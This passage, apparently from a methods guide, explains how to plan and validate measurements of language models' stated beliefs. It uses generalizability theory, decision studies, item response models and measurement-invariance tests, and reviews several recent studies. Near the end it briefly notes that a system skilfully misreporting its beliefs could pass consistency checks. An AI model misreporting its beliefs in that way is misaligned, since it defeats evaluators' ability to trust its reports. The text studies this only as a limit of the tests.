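10. Replace the missing answers with extreme values in each direction and see whether the conclusion holds.

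## Choosing the number of wordings, personas and repeats

In the invented minimum-wage study, 20 wordings, 30 personas and 5 repeats gave 3,000 answers, and the average log-odds had a standard error of 0.188. With money for another 3,000 answers, the researcher could double the number of wordings, personas or repeats. Only one of these choices would reduce the standard error much, and the researcher can work out which from the variances in the first study.

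The methods for this kind of planning come from educational testing. Lee Cronbach and colleagues brought them together in 1972 in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, under the name generalizability theory.

### Objects, facets and universes

Classical test theory splits a score into a true score and a single error term, which generalizability theory divides further by source. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the idea with a fictional investigator, Mary Smith, who wants to measure how well people write. The people are her object of measurement because she wants a score for each of them. Essay prompts and raters are facets, meaning sets of similar conditions under which she could observe a person. Her universe of admissible observations contains every pairing of prompt and rater that she would accept.

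Smith has to choose that universe herself. If she admits only college instructors with a PhD in English as raters, her results may not be much use to someone who wants to know how high-school teachers would mark the essays. This is like choosing the target population in a belief study.

A generalizability study first collects scores and estimates the variance components, using methods like those described earlier for fitting mixed-effects models. A decision study then predicts the precision of other designs by dividing each component by the number of conditions it would be averaged over. Smith's variances are 0.06 for prompts, 0.02 for raters, 0.15 for the person-by-prompt interaction and 0.04 for the person-by-rater interaction. Adding prompts would therefore improve her precision more than adding raters, and a fourth rater would barely improve it.

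In *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, Shavelson (1991) passes on Cronbach's advice to use a crossed design in the first stage, because the researcher can then estimate every component. The researcher can also use crossed data to predict the precision of a nested design, but not the reverse.

### Spending the next 3,000 answers

The invented study can serve as a generalizability study. Its variances were 0.10 for wording, 0.90 for persona, 0.20 for their interaction and 0.30 for repeats. For a crossed design, the standard error of the average is

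√(0.10/wordings + 0.90/personas + 0.20/(wordings × personas) + 0.30/all answers)

| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wordings, 30 personas, 5 repeats | 3,000 | 0.188 |
| Twice the wordings | 6,000 | 0.181 |
| Twice the repeats | 6,000 | 0.188 |
| Twice the personas | 6,000 | 0.142 |
| 20 wordings, 30 personas, 1 repeat | 600 | 0.189 |
| 8 wordings, 75 personas, 1 repeat | 600 | 0.159 |
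| 300 personas, each answering 2 of 20 wordings once | 600 | 0.094 |

Of the three options, only doubling the personas is worthwhile. The first study also collected more answers than it needed, since four-fifths of them lowered the standard error by only 0.001. The last design in the table halves the original standard error with a fifth as many answers, and narrows the 95% interval from 61–76% to 65–73%. No persona answers every wording, so the design isn't fully crossed, but each wording still gets 30 answers.

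Collecting answers is usually the easiest part of such a study. With 300 personas, most of the work is finding descriptions that represent the target population and checking that the differences between them don't come from whoever wrote them.

All of this assumes that the personas are a sample. If the researcher only wants the average across these 30, persona becomes a fixed facet and its variance drops out of the formula. The average of the same 3,000 answers then has a standard error of 0.074, nearly all of it from wording, and doubling the number of wordings lowers it to 0.052. Brennan warns that an estimate for a narrower universe looks more precise only because it supports a narrower claim. Fixing every facet makes the error zero by definition, although no real procedure is free of error.

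The projections also depend on variance estimates that are themselves uncertain. With 30 personas, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between personas ran from 0.76 to 1.28. Doubling the number of personas might therefore give a standard error from about 0.12 to 0.18.

### Ranking personas and stating a level

So far the aim has been to estimate a single average. If a researcher instead wants to know which personas rate the claim highest, the persona becomes the object of measurement. Shavelson calls a decision that depends only on rank order a relative decision. An absolute decision depends on the level itself. Passing a driving test, for example, doesn't depend on how other candidates did.

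The two need different definitions of error. If all personas answer the same wordings, a wording that raises every answer equally leaves the ranking alone, so relative error includes only the interactions with persona and the repeat noise. Absolute error also includes the variance of the wordings. Each kind of error has a reliability coefficient:

relative coefficient = persona variance / (persona variance + relative error)

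absolute coefficient = persona variance / (persona variance + absolute error)

The relative coefficient, usually called the generalizability coefficient, applies to comparisons such as "the economist is more confident than the union organiser", while the absolute coefficient, usually called the index of dependability, applies to estimates of a persona's level, such as "the union organiser puts it at 38%".

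| Answers per persona | Relative error | Absolute error | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 5 repeats | 0.260 | 0.360 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 1 wording, unlimited repeats | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 5 wordings, 1 repeat | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 20 wordings, 5 repeats | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

One answer to each of five wordings ranks the personas better than any number of answers to one wording. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) derives the same kind of limit for tests in which one language model judges the replies of others. Using 350,000 judgements, Anand estimated that the relative coefficient on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, could not exceed 0.60 with a single judge scoring replies from 0 to 5, however many questions the test contained. Reaching 0.80 with 30 questions would take 25 judges.

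Those figures depend on which judges are included. When Anand dropped three judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, the ceiling rose to 0.80 and the number of judges needed fell to five. In a smaller experiment with questions from several tests, asking judges which of two replies was better raised the ceiling further, to 0.99. With that format, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first. A belief study might gain more from a better answer format than from a larger sample, but a pilot would be needed to check.

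Like an ICC, a coefficient looks worse when the personas nearly agree. Anand therefore prefers the minimum detectable difference, which is about 1.96 × √(2 × relative error). For two personas with 20 wordings and 5 repeats each, it is 0.32 in log-odds, or about 6 percentage points near the study's average. With a single wording and 5 repeats, it is 1.41, which is too large to tell most pairs of personas apart.

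Neither coefficient measures accuracy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) found a similar problem when they compared 16 language models' ratings of school mathematics lesson transcripts with estimates of how much the teachers' pupils had learned. The choice of language model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the mismatch, and much of the rest was common to all the models. Averaging over more models would not remove this shared error.

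### What repeats are for

Going from one repeat to five lowered the standard error only from 0.189 to 0.188. In some systems, repeats help even less. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a study of cultural values in the decision system Jev, found an intraclass correlation of 0.997 across 30 identical calls. It rightly based its intervals on 12 matched persona profiles rather than counting the calls as independent observations.

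Repeats are still needed to separate noise from interaction. Suppose a researcher has one answer per combination, treats the whole leftover variance of 0.50 as repeat noise, and plans to compare personas using one wording and 50 repeats. The predicted error variance for each persona is 0.50/50 = 0.01, which gives a standard error of 0.10. But 0.20 of the leftover variance is interaction, which repeats don't reduce, and only the remaining 0.30 is noise. The actual error variance is therefore 0.20 + 0.30/50 = 0.206, and the standard error is 0.45.

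The mistake is harmless if the new design also has one answer per combination, because the interaction and the noise are then divided by the same number. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) had one score for each of 14,400 combinations of writer, task and two parts of an automated essay scorer. Such data let us predict the effect of adding tasks, but not of scoring the same essay again.

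Repeats also have to be newly generated. When Anand first collected three judgements of each reply, the service that passed on the requests had saved the first response and returned exact copies of it in 99.8% of cases. The repeat variance therefore came out as zero. Anand found the problem because the records included an identifier for each response.

### Total evaluation error

Messing (2026) makes the most detailed use of decision studies on language models so far, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Messing calls the approach total evaluation error and applies it to test scores and text classification, not beliefs, but its structure is close to that of the invented study. Messing models a score as an average, plus effects for the test item, instruction wording, temperature and judge, plus their interactions and repeat noise.

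Messing classifies each factor as random or fixed. Wordings and judges are random, so the intervals are meant to cover new ones. Choices that don't average out, such as whether judges give ratings or pick the better of two replies, call for a separate comparison of the results under each option. With the temperature left aside, the projection has the same form as before:

variance of the average = item/N + wording/V + judge/J + interactions + repeats/(N × V × J × R)

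Here N, V, J and R are the numbers of items, wordings, judges and repeats, and each interaction is divided by the numbers for the factors in it. Adding items shrinks every term except those for wording and judge. As the data grow, an interval that omits those two terms keeps narrowing around the average of one arbitrary configuration, so it becomes less likely to contain the right value.

Messing's main example is AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three language models judged whether each of 141 replies from four systems was safe, eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 judgements for about $12. The interaction between reply and judge accounted for about 44% of the total variance, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The judges agreed fairly well on the overall rate of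 safe replies, which was 94%, but disagreed about which borderline replies were safe.

The decision study compared larger designs with a baseline of one wording, one judge and one repeat. Using three wordings and three judges, still with one repeat, would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. The full design would require 120 times as many judgments as the baseline and cut the standard error by only another 3%.

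On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing simulated three ways to allocate the same number of calls. Asking each question three times wasted two-thirds of them. Using one wording and as many questions as possible reduced the error until all 200 questions in the pool were in use. After that, only extra wordings reduced it. The design chosen using the decision study had half the error of standard single-wording evaluation.

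Ordinary intervals, which count only the variation between items, were too narrow throughout. On AILuminate, their standard error was 43% too small, and the 95% intervals contained the right value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for Messing's method. For ratings of political ideology, ordinary intervals contained the right value 49% of the time, compared with 93% for Messing's. In a later version of the paper, Messing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two replies. The share of ordinary intervals containing the right value there fell to 78% with 2,000 comparisons.

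The largest headline error, an ordinary standard error 57% too small on MMLU, needs careful interpretation because the wider interval allows for the choice of system tested as well as the choice of wording. Someone reporting the score of one named system has no reason to count differences between systems as error. If the ordinary intervals were really 57% too narrow, they would contain the right value about 60% of the time, but in Messing's MMLU simulation they did so 91–93% of the time. Messing's own intervals contained it at least 98% of the time, so they were somewhat too wide.

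The share of variance due to wording also depends heavily on which wordings the researcher includes. The later version leaves out a fifth MMLU wording that didn't ask for a letter as the answer, so many replies were cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Leaving the wording out is defensible because it didn't ask for the same kind of answer, but including this one faulty prompt could have reversed the conclusion that wording hardly matters.

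The share for item and judge also depends on the scale. It is 44% when the safe/unsafe verdicts are analysed as plain probabilities, as Messing did, and 87% in log-odds. Messing also acknowledges that the method doesn't separate out the variation that comes from written reasoning, or cases where a judge favours a particular system, and that all the tests were in English. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded Messing's salary for the work.

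A belief study that collects stated probabilities has no judge, so the 44% doesn't apply to it. The planning method still applies, as does Messing's finding that a pilot study led to much the same design recommendations as a full run 4.5 times as large. Messing's formula for how much a developer gains by trying several configurations and publishing the best one also applies. The expected gain is the standard deviation between configurations multiplied by the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per configuration. In the invented study, wordings have a standard deviation of 0.32, so a researcher who tried ten and reported only the highest would report a belief of about 78% instead of 69%.

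### The same variance as signal and as error

Whether a variance component is signal or error depends on the object of measurement. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), the object is the patient, so differences between the language models that do the rating are error. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, by Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), the objects were 30 students of Chinese, and disagreement among two human and seven AI raters counted as error. Anand, however, wants to rank the systems being tested, so differences between language models are the signal. Anand describes Messing's work as taking the item as its object, which suits asking how well judges label each reply but not which system is best.

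Variance between wordings can also count as either signal or error, depending on what a study measures. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands language models recommend, puts the variance between prompts in the numerator of its coefficient and treats the interactions of prompts with repeats and with language models as error. In the minimum-wage study, all the wordings are meant to ask the same thing, so variance between them can only be error.

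*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five language models on four safety tests, each run with four kinds of supporting software. The relative coefficient, which measures how reliably the models can be ranked, was 0.25, mainly because different models did well on different tests. It was projected to reach only 0.51 with twelve tests and eight kinds of software. Because there were just five models, the 95% interval for the 0.25 estimate ran from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be anything from worthless to quite good.

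*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers far more objects, over 4,000 language models from a public leaderboard. About 40% of the variance in their scores was linked to model size. Someone studying the effect of size would want to keep that variance, while someone comparing training methods would want to remove it.

*Answering the persona, not the person* treats the variance between personas as its main result. It measured the variance explained by persona descriptions and divided it by the variance of real people's answers. The result was 0.62 for Gemini's answers and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini's, but only 0.19 for the answers of the people described. For a researcher estimating one average belief for Gemini, the variance between personas would be the largest obstacle to a precise estimate.

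### When the object is a belief

A study of one language model's average belief in one claim has only one object of measurement. Neither coefficient applies, because both need variance between objects in the numerator. The right measure of precision is the standard error of the average. A high coefficient can even mislead here, as in the invented study, where the reliability for ranking personas is 0.99 but the interval for the average belief runs from 61% to 76%.

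When a study includes many claims, the claims can be the objects of measurement. A researcher who wants to know which of 50 claims a language model finds most credible can ignore a persona's tendency to agree with everything, because it raises every claim's score equally. The interaction between persona and claim still counts as error.

Persona variance makes the average less certain, but in a belief study it is also a finding, because it measures how much the belief depends on the persona the language model is playing. The researcher therefore has to plan for precise estimates of both the average and the spread across personas.

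If persona averages are normally distributed, the relative margin of error for their standard deviation is about 1.96/√(2 × (personas − 1)). For 30 personas this is 26%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 190 personas, even if each gives enough answers to make its average almost noise-free. Noisier averages require more personas, but not many more. The design with 300 personas and two answers each still has a margin of about 10%, so its 600 answers measure the spread better than the original 3,000 did.

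Repeating the question in 100 of that design's combinations, to separate the interaction from repeat noise, would bring the total to 700 answers.

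## Testing whether one belief explains answers to different questions

The plan for 700 answers treats every wording as an equally good measure of one belief. Suppose one of the 20 wordings asks whether a café owner should worry about a higher minimum wage. The answers might depend more on sympathy for small businesses than on an estimate of teenage employment. The software would still average them in and report the discrepancy as wording variance or interaction. A variance component measures how much answers differ, so it can't show whether they measure the same thing. To test that, a researcher has to check whether answers to different questions rise and fall together as a single belief would predict. The belief is then a latent variable, an unobserved quantity inferred from the pattern of several answers.

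### Discrimination and difficulty

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that educational testers use to infer a pupil's ability from answers to exam questions. A common version for yes/no answers is

log-odds of a yes = discrimination × (belief − difficulty)

A question's difficulty is the level of belief at which yes and no are equally likely. Its discrimination is how sharply the probability of a yes rises as the belief gets stronger. The table shows three invented questions put to two personas, one with a belief of −1 and the other with a belief of +1.

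| Question | Discrimination | Difficulty | Yes at −1 | Yes at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a higher minimum wage reduce teenage employment? | 2 | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| Is it almost certain to do so? | 2 | 1.5 | 1% | 27% |
| Should a café owner worry about it? | 0.2 | 0 | 45% | 55% |

The question about near-certainty helps distinguish strong believers from moderate ones. The café question barely measures the belief, so averaging it with the others makes the two personas look more alike than they are.

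The earlier mixed-effects model for yes/no answers, without its interaction term, is a special case in which every question has a discrimination of 1. The belief is μ plus the persona's shift, and the difficulty is the wording's shift with its sign reversed. Educational testers call this the Rasch model. To let the discriminations vary, the researcher needs more data and has to fix the scale, usually by giving the beliefs a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise, doubling every belief and difficulty while halving every discrimination would leave the probabilities unchanged.

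### Prompts as test items

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, applied the Rasch model to prompt wording. Their method, PromptEval, gives each prompt template a parameter for how well the language model does with it, and each test question a difficulty. The log-odds of a correct answer are the template's parameter minus the question's difficulty. The researcher runs a small share of the combinations, spread evenly over templates and questions, and uses the fitted model to predict the rest. On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the spread of scores across 100 templates from 2% of the combinations, as many answers as two templates would normally need. The estimates can include the median score and the 5th percentile, which Maia Polo and colleagues take as a guide to what a user with no skill in prompting might get.

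A study of many claims could use the same method, measuring agreement instead of correctness. But the basic version assumes that each template shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every question. Its results also apply only to the chosen pool of templates.

For ratings, the graded response model uses

log-odds of a rating of k or higher = discrimination × (latent value − threshold k)

Unlike the ordinal model described earlier, this model gives each wording its own discrimination and thresholds. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used it to test seven language models as judges of texts and images. Each judge graded the same material with an original prompt and with three copies containing typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. The latent value is the quality of the graded text or image, which is the same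 for all four prompts, so any effect of the edits has to appear in the discriminations and thresholds.

Choi and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of variance in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and a score for how much the judges' use of the rating scale changed between prompts. They wanted a reliability of at least 0.7 and a change score of at most 0.1, but no judge met both targets on every criterion. For images, reliability was 0.80–0.96, but the change scores were 0.16–1.32. The estimates of image quality were therefore precise, even though trivial edits to the prompts changed how the judges used the scale. The estimates weren't necessarily accurate, because the judges' ratings of images barely correlated with people's.

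More detailed instructions lowered GPT-4o's change score for the naturalness of dialogue from 0.28 to 0.10, and also asking for written reasoning lowered it to 0.01. But adding the reasoning worsened GPT-4o-mini's score on all five dialogue criteria. Choi and colleagues treat a full rephrasing as a new instrument that needs its own test. The wordings in a belief study are full rephrasings, so their discriminations and thresholds may well differ more than those of the prompts here did.

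Item response models can also treat refusals as data. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, fitted one model to whether a language model declined to answer each of 105 political prompts, and another to the answers it gave. They tested two language models, each in its original version, one trained to be liberal and one trained to be conservative. The original versions often avoided taking a position, which a forced choice would have recorded as a political leaning. However, Wachter and colleagues collected 105 repeats from each version and counted them as 630 responses per prompt. Because these responses come from only six versions, the estimates of how well each prompt separates liberal from conservative language models are less certain than they would be with 630 independent responses.

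### Measurement invariance

Suppose the union organiser and the economist both put the chance of lower teenage employment at 60%. Asked whether they would oppose the rise, the economist says yes and the organiser, out of loyalty to the union, says no. Their answers differ but their beliefs don't. To compare personas, a researcher needs questions that relate to the belief in the same way under each of them, a property called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the formal definition, which for personas becomes

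P(answer given belief and persona) = P(answer given belief)

Weaker forms of measurement invariance include metric invariance, which requires a question to have the same discrimination in every group, and scalar invariance, which also requires the same difficulty. Without scalar invariance, a gap between two personas' averages may come from questions working differently for each persona rather than from a difference in belief.

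Researchers usually test invariance by forcing the parameters to be equal across groups and seeing how much worse the statistical model fits. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) uses the usual limits for two standard measures of fit, allowing the comparative fit index to fall by 0.010 and the root mean square error of approximation to rise by 0.015. The same comparison works for one question at a time. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) found that two of seven questions worked differently in two language versions of a survey about AI agents in online dating. An analysis that assumed invariance found almost no difference in attitudes between the language groups. A difference of 0.20 appeared once those two questions could have different parameters in each group, because the difference in the questions had been cancelling it out. In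 a belief study, the same mistake could make a persona seem to share the default assistant's belief when it doesn't.

In the invented study, the wording × persona interaction, which has a variance of 0.20, measures departures from equal difficulty. Random departures mostly average out over 20 wordings, but they don't if most of the wordings mention employers' costs and so push the organiser's answers in the same direction. Testing for equal discrimination requires many claims, because discrimination shows only in how answers change as the belief changes, and a persona has only one belief about each claim.

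Saying that the organiser is more doubtful than the economist compares two groups, and the comparison is only as good as the invariance of the questions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite earlier work in which language models' answers to personality questionnaires failed invariance tests. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) points out that human data often fail these tests across cultures, and calls their use as a sign of a language model's capability "both trivial and irrelevant". That is a fair objection to treating a good fit as evidence of a human-like personality, but the tests are still needed for comparing groups.

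### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder have run the most thorough test of whether one belief explains different kinds of answers. Nine language models answered 16 questions about 500 cases in each of three fields (kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and social science experiments). One question asked for a probability, one for a five-point rating of likelihood, and one for a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 asked for yes/no decisions, such as whether to screen a patient.

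Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For example, one prompt asked the language model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another stated that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that would gain 4 points or lose 1. The right answer to all three is yes if the probability of disease is at least 1/(4 + 1) = 20%. The other sets had thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33%.

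The statistical model gives each case a single latent belief, *z*, between 0 and 1:

stated probability = a random draw from a beta distribution with mean z

log-odds of a yes to question j = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z

log-odds that rating j is k or lower = τ_jk − β_j × log-odds of z

A beta distribution is a bell-like or skewed curve confined to values between 0 and 1. It anchors the scale, so that a *z* of 0.3 means a belief of 30%. The other two lines are item response models with cases in place of pupils. The discrimination is β, and the difficulty, in log-odds, is −α/β. If α is 2.77 and β is 2, the difficulty is −1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 20%, and a belief of 30% leads to a yes 75% of the time. With the same difficulty and a β of 10, the same belief leads to a yes more than 99% of the time.

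This test needs two assumptions, because without such limits a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour. The first is that the answers are independent once *z* is known, so the belief has to account for every correlation between them. The second is that β is positive, so a yes becomes more likely as the belief rises.

For each language model and field, Smolin and Wilder estimated the parameters on about 64% of the cases and used another 16% to decide when to stop fitting. In the remaining cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable language models scored about 0.8–0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90%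 of the variance in their answers. Weaker language models scored much lower.

The most capable systems' decisions were also predictable in settings not used to fit the statistical model. Parameters estimated from two of the three framings (thresholds, costs and bets) predicted decisions in the third, and parameters estimated from two fields did the same for the remaining field. For these systems, the predictions accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variance.

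Adding a second latent number for each case barely changed the predictions in any of the 27 combinations of language model and field. If the decisions had depended on how serious a disease would be as well as how likely it was, two numbers should have predicted them better than one. More flexible curves made no difference either. These results don't rule out a constant trait such as reluctance to bet, because a trait that is the same in every case goes into α and doesn't appear as a second dimension.

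For the best systems, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, with performance measured as concordance minus 0.5. If the other answers together had a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability had 0.87, the figure would be 0.37/0.40, or 93%. A researcher working with a capable language model can therefore ask only for a probability and use the rest of the budget for personas. Relying on the stated probability alone lost more predictive performance for several weaker systems, especially in forecasting experiments.

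Smolin and Wilder estimated the belief at which each system switched to yes. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, whereas the thresholds of two weaker systems, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, depended on the framing and were often higher for bets. A system that gives an event a 60% probability and then turns down a favourable bet on it may therefore have one belief and a stricter threshold for betting, rather than being incoherent. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this. In that case, the framings differ in difficulty, and a researcher can estimate the difference and correct for it.

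The results for the weaker systems call for some caution because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which all 16 answers were readable. This left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and all of them for GPT-5.6 Terra. A more general worry is that every prompt contained the full evidence about the case. Any competent reader should give a 70-year-old with high blood pressure a higher probability and more screening than a healthy 25-year-old. High concordance across cases might therefore reflect the evidence in the prompts more than a belief that the system carries from one question to the next.

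### Branching after a stretch of reasoning

A second experiment in the same study is relevant to that worry because it compares answers about a single case. Smolin and Wilder asked a language model to reason about each case five separate times, without requesting a number. They then made five copies of each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability after each copy. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers per field for each of two language models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

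The intraclass correlation was typically about 0.5, so about half the variance in the answers about one case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning that preceded them. If the answers about a case had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average answers after different pieces of reasoning would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and so would repeated answers after the same piece.

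Smolin and Wilder also produced 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers given after the same reasoning usually predicted each other better than answers given after different reasoning about the same case. The evidence about the case was the same in both comparisons, so the difference must come from something the reasoning had settled. Answers given after different reasoning still predicted each other to some extent.

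The results suggest that the weights and the conversation each account for part of a belief. The weights and the evidence together produce a typical answer that is shared across conversations, and each conversation then moves away from it as the model reasons. An estimate of the model's overall belief should therefore average over separate pieces of reasoning, because repeated answers after the same reasoning describe only that conversation. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, 25 answers drawn from five pieces of reasoning estimate the average only about as precisely as eight answers that each follow their own reasoning.

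The experiment used two language models, neither among the strongest, and didn't vary the persona. A persona might act like a piece of reasoning and shift the belief for the whole conversation, or it might change how the questions relate to the belief.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

The evidence that one belief explains answers to different questions is weaker in studies of values and personality. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open language models standard questionnaires about values and personality. They also measured the probability each model assigned to 520 prewritten replies to real users' queries. Human raters had linked these replies to the same values and traits. A model's values or traits ranked similarly on two questionnaires about the same subject, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77,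 but the correlations between questionnaires and reply probabilities averaged only 0.11–0.31.

The internal consistency of the questionnaires disappeared too. The value or trait that an item was meant to measure explained 53% of the variation in scores on the values questionnaire and 49% on the personality one, compared with 23% and 9% expected by chance. For reply probabilities, it explained no more than chance. Song and colleagues suspected that language models detect what an item measures from words such as "forgiving", and answer accordingly. When they rewrote the items to be less obvious, the share explained fell from 49% to 24% on the personality questionnaire. On the values questionnaire it fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance.

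The contrast was sharper when the language models took on personas defined by age, sex, education or politics. Their questionnaire answers shifted in roughly the same direction as those of real people in such groups, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity for reply probabilities was −0.03.

However, reply probabilities are a noisy measure because the probability of an exact text depends on its length and phrasing as well as its content. Song and colleagues found the same gap after adjusting for length, but phrasing is harder to remove. Even in human ratings of the same replies, the intended value explained only 8% of the variation, compared with 2% by chance. The study gives good reason to distrust questionnaire scores as predictions of behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the language models have no stable values.

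Kocielnik and colleagues argue instead that researchers have been asking questions that are too broad. Even in people, personality traits predict particular actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. They therefore asked 11 language models about their attitudes and intentions in a specific task, such as keeping an honest record of their own confidence or resisting pressure to agree. Broad personality traits did not predict the models' behaviour, but these task-specific answers correlated with it at 0.40 on average when both were in the same conversation, about as well as in people. That average leaves out a test of implicit bias.

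When self-reports and behaviour came from separate conversations, the correlation between them held up fairly well for honesty, falling from 0.67 to 0.53, but for giving in to pressure it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Self-reports about pressure were fairly similar from one conversation to another, but the behaviour was not, apparently because the questionnaire had influenced it when both were in the same conversation. Only two of the 11 language models kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

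Assigning 30 personas made the self-reports more consistent across conversations in most cases but didn't restore their link with behaviour for any of the other nine. If a study collects only stated answers, its estimate of the variance between personas may therefore reflect what the personas say and not how they act. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend measuring self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations when the aim is to predict behaviour in real use.

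*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 statements designed for language models, covering habits such as excessive refusal and flattery. Each of the 25 models answered every statement 30 times. Even so, their self-reports didn't track their behaviour, except for how wordy they were.

These findings are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's because the tasks differ. A kidney-disease question has a definite subject and comes with evidence, whereas a system responding to "I am a forgiving person" has to summarise its own conduct. The minimum-wage question is closer to the kidney-disease one. Stances on moral or political questions are probably in between, and researchers should check them against behaviour before calling them beliefs.

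### Ratings of internal states

Asking a question can also change the thing it is meant to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied eight small and medium-sized language models in 800 ten-turn conversations. They trained probes to estimate concepts such as happiness from a model's internal activity, then compared the estimates with the model's own rating of its happiness from 0 to 9. Their mixed-effects model had random effects for conversation and topic.

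A rise of one standard deviation in the probe reading taken before the question was associated with a rise of only 0.02–0.11 standard deviations in the rating. For the reading taken just after the question, the associated rise was 0.09–0.33 standard deviations. Asking the question moved the probe reading by about three standard deviations, and so did asking a neutral question about the length of the previous reply. The rating was most closely related to the probe for its own concept in only 9 of 32 combinations of language model and concept.

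The ratings changed when Martorell and Bianchi directly altered the internal activity, so they carry some information about it. But they mainly measure the network's state as it prepares to answer, which is narrower than what they appear to measure. The ratings were about moods, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters. This is less of a problem for measuring a belief about employment, because the researcher wants to know how the model answers when asked. The risk returns when one conversation contains several questions, but asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation avoids it.

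### Probabilities that break the rules

Smolin and Wilder cite work by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which language models' stated probabilities violate the rules of probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models follow one of these rules on medical cases. Suppose a language model estimates that 40% of patients like this one smoke, and that the chance of disease is 30% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers. Its overall probability of disease should then be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%. If it gives 25% when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent. The language models usually made larger errors of this kind than a simple statistical predictor trained on the real data, and no language model was consistently the best.

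Yamin and colleagues also checked stated probabilities against decisions, which they collected in separate conversations. If a stated probability captures all of a system's information about a patient's condition, adding the system's decision should not improve a prediction of the true diagnosis based on that probability. Adding the decision improved the prediction in all 16 combinations of system and task, reducing error by an average of about 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The stated probabilities were therefore incomplete, but only slightly for the stronger systems. A system that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could still pass both this test and a test of whether its decisions follow its stated probabilities, so passing both would not prove sincerity.

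The systems that did best on decisions weren't reliably the best at obeying the probability rule. This supports the main reply to the critics, that the two kinds of coherence are separate. The rules of probability connect beliefs about different claims, whereas a latent belief connects different answers about one claim. People also break the rules of probability, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and we still predict their behaviour from their beliefs.

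*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from different conversations often violated the rules of probability, but that stronger language models gave mostly coherent answers within a single dialogue. We would expect this pattern if a model settled on a somewhat different belief in each conversation, but it could also arise because a model that can see its earlier answers keeps its later ones consistent with them. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger language models break several of the rules less often. Until violations are rare, a researcher should estimate a model's belief in each claim directly instead of calculating it from beliefs about other claims.

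Smolin and Wilder's method could be extended to test invariance between personas. A researcher would ask the default assistant for probabilities and decisions about 50 or more claims, and estimate α and β for each kind of decision. The researcher would then ask the union organiser the same questions, and predict its decisions from its stated probabilities and the default assistant's α and β. The decisions should be ones that the role doesn't dictate. If the predictions are about as accurate as they are for the default assistant, the researcher can reasonably treat the gap between 73% and 38% as a difference in belief. If the organiser states 38% but its decisions fit 73%, the lower figure is probably part of the role.

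## How much answers vary with wording, persona and conversation

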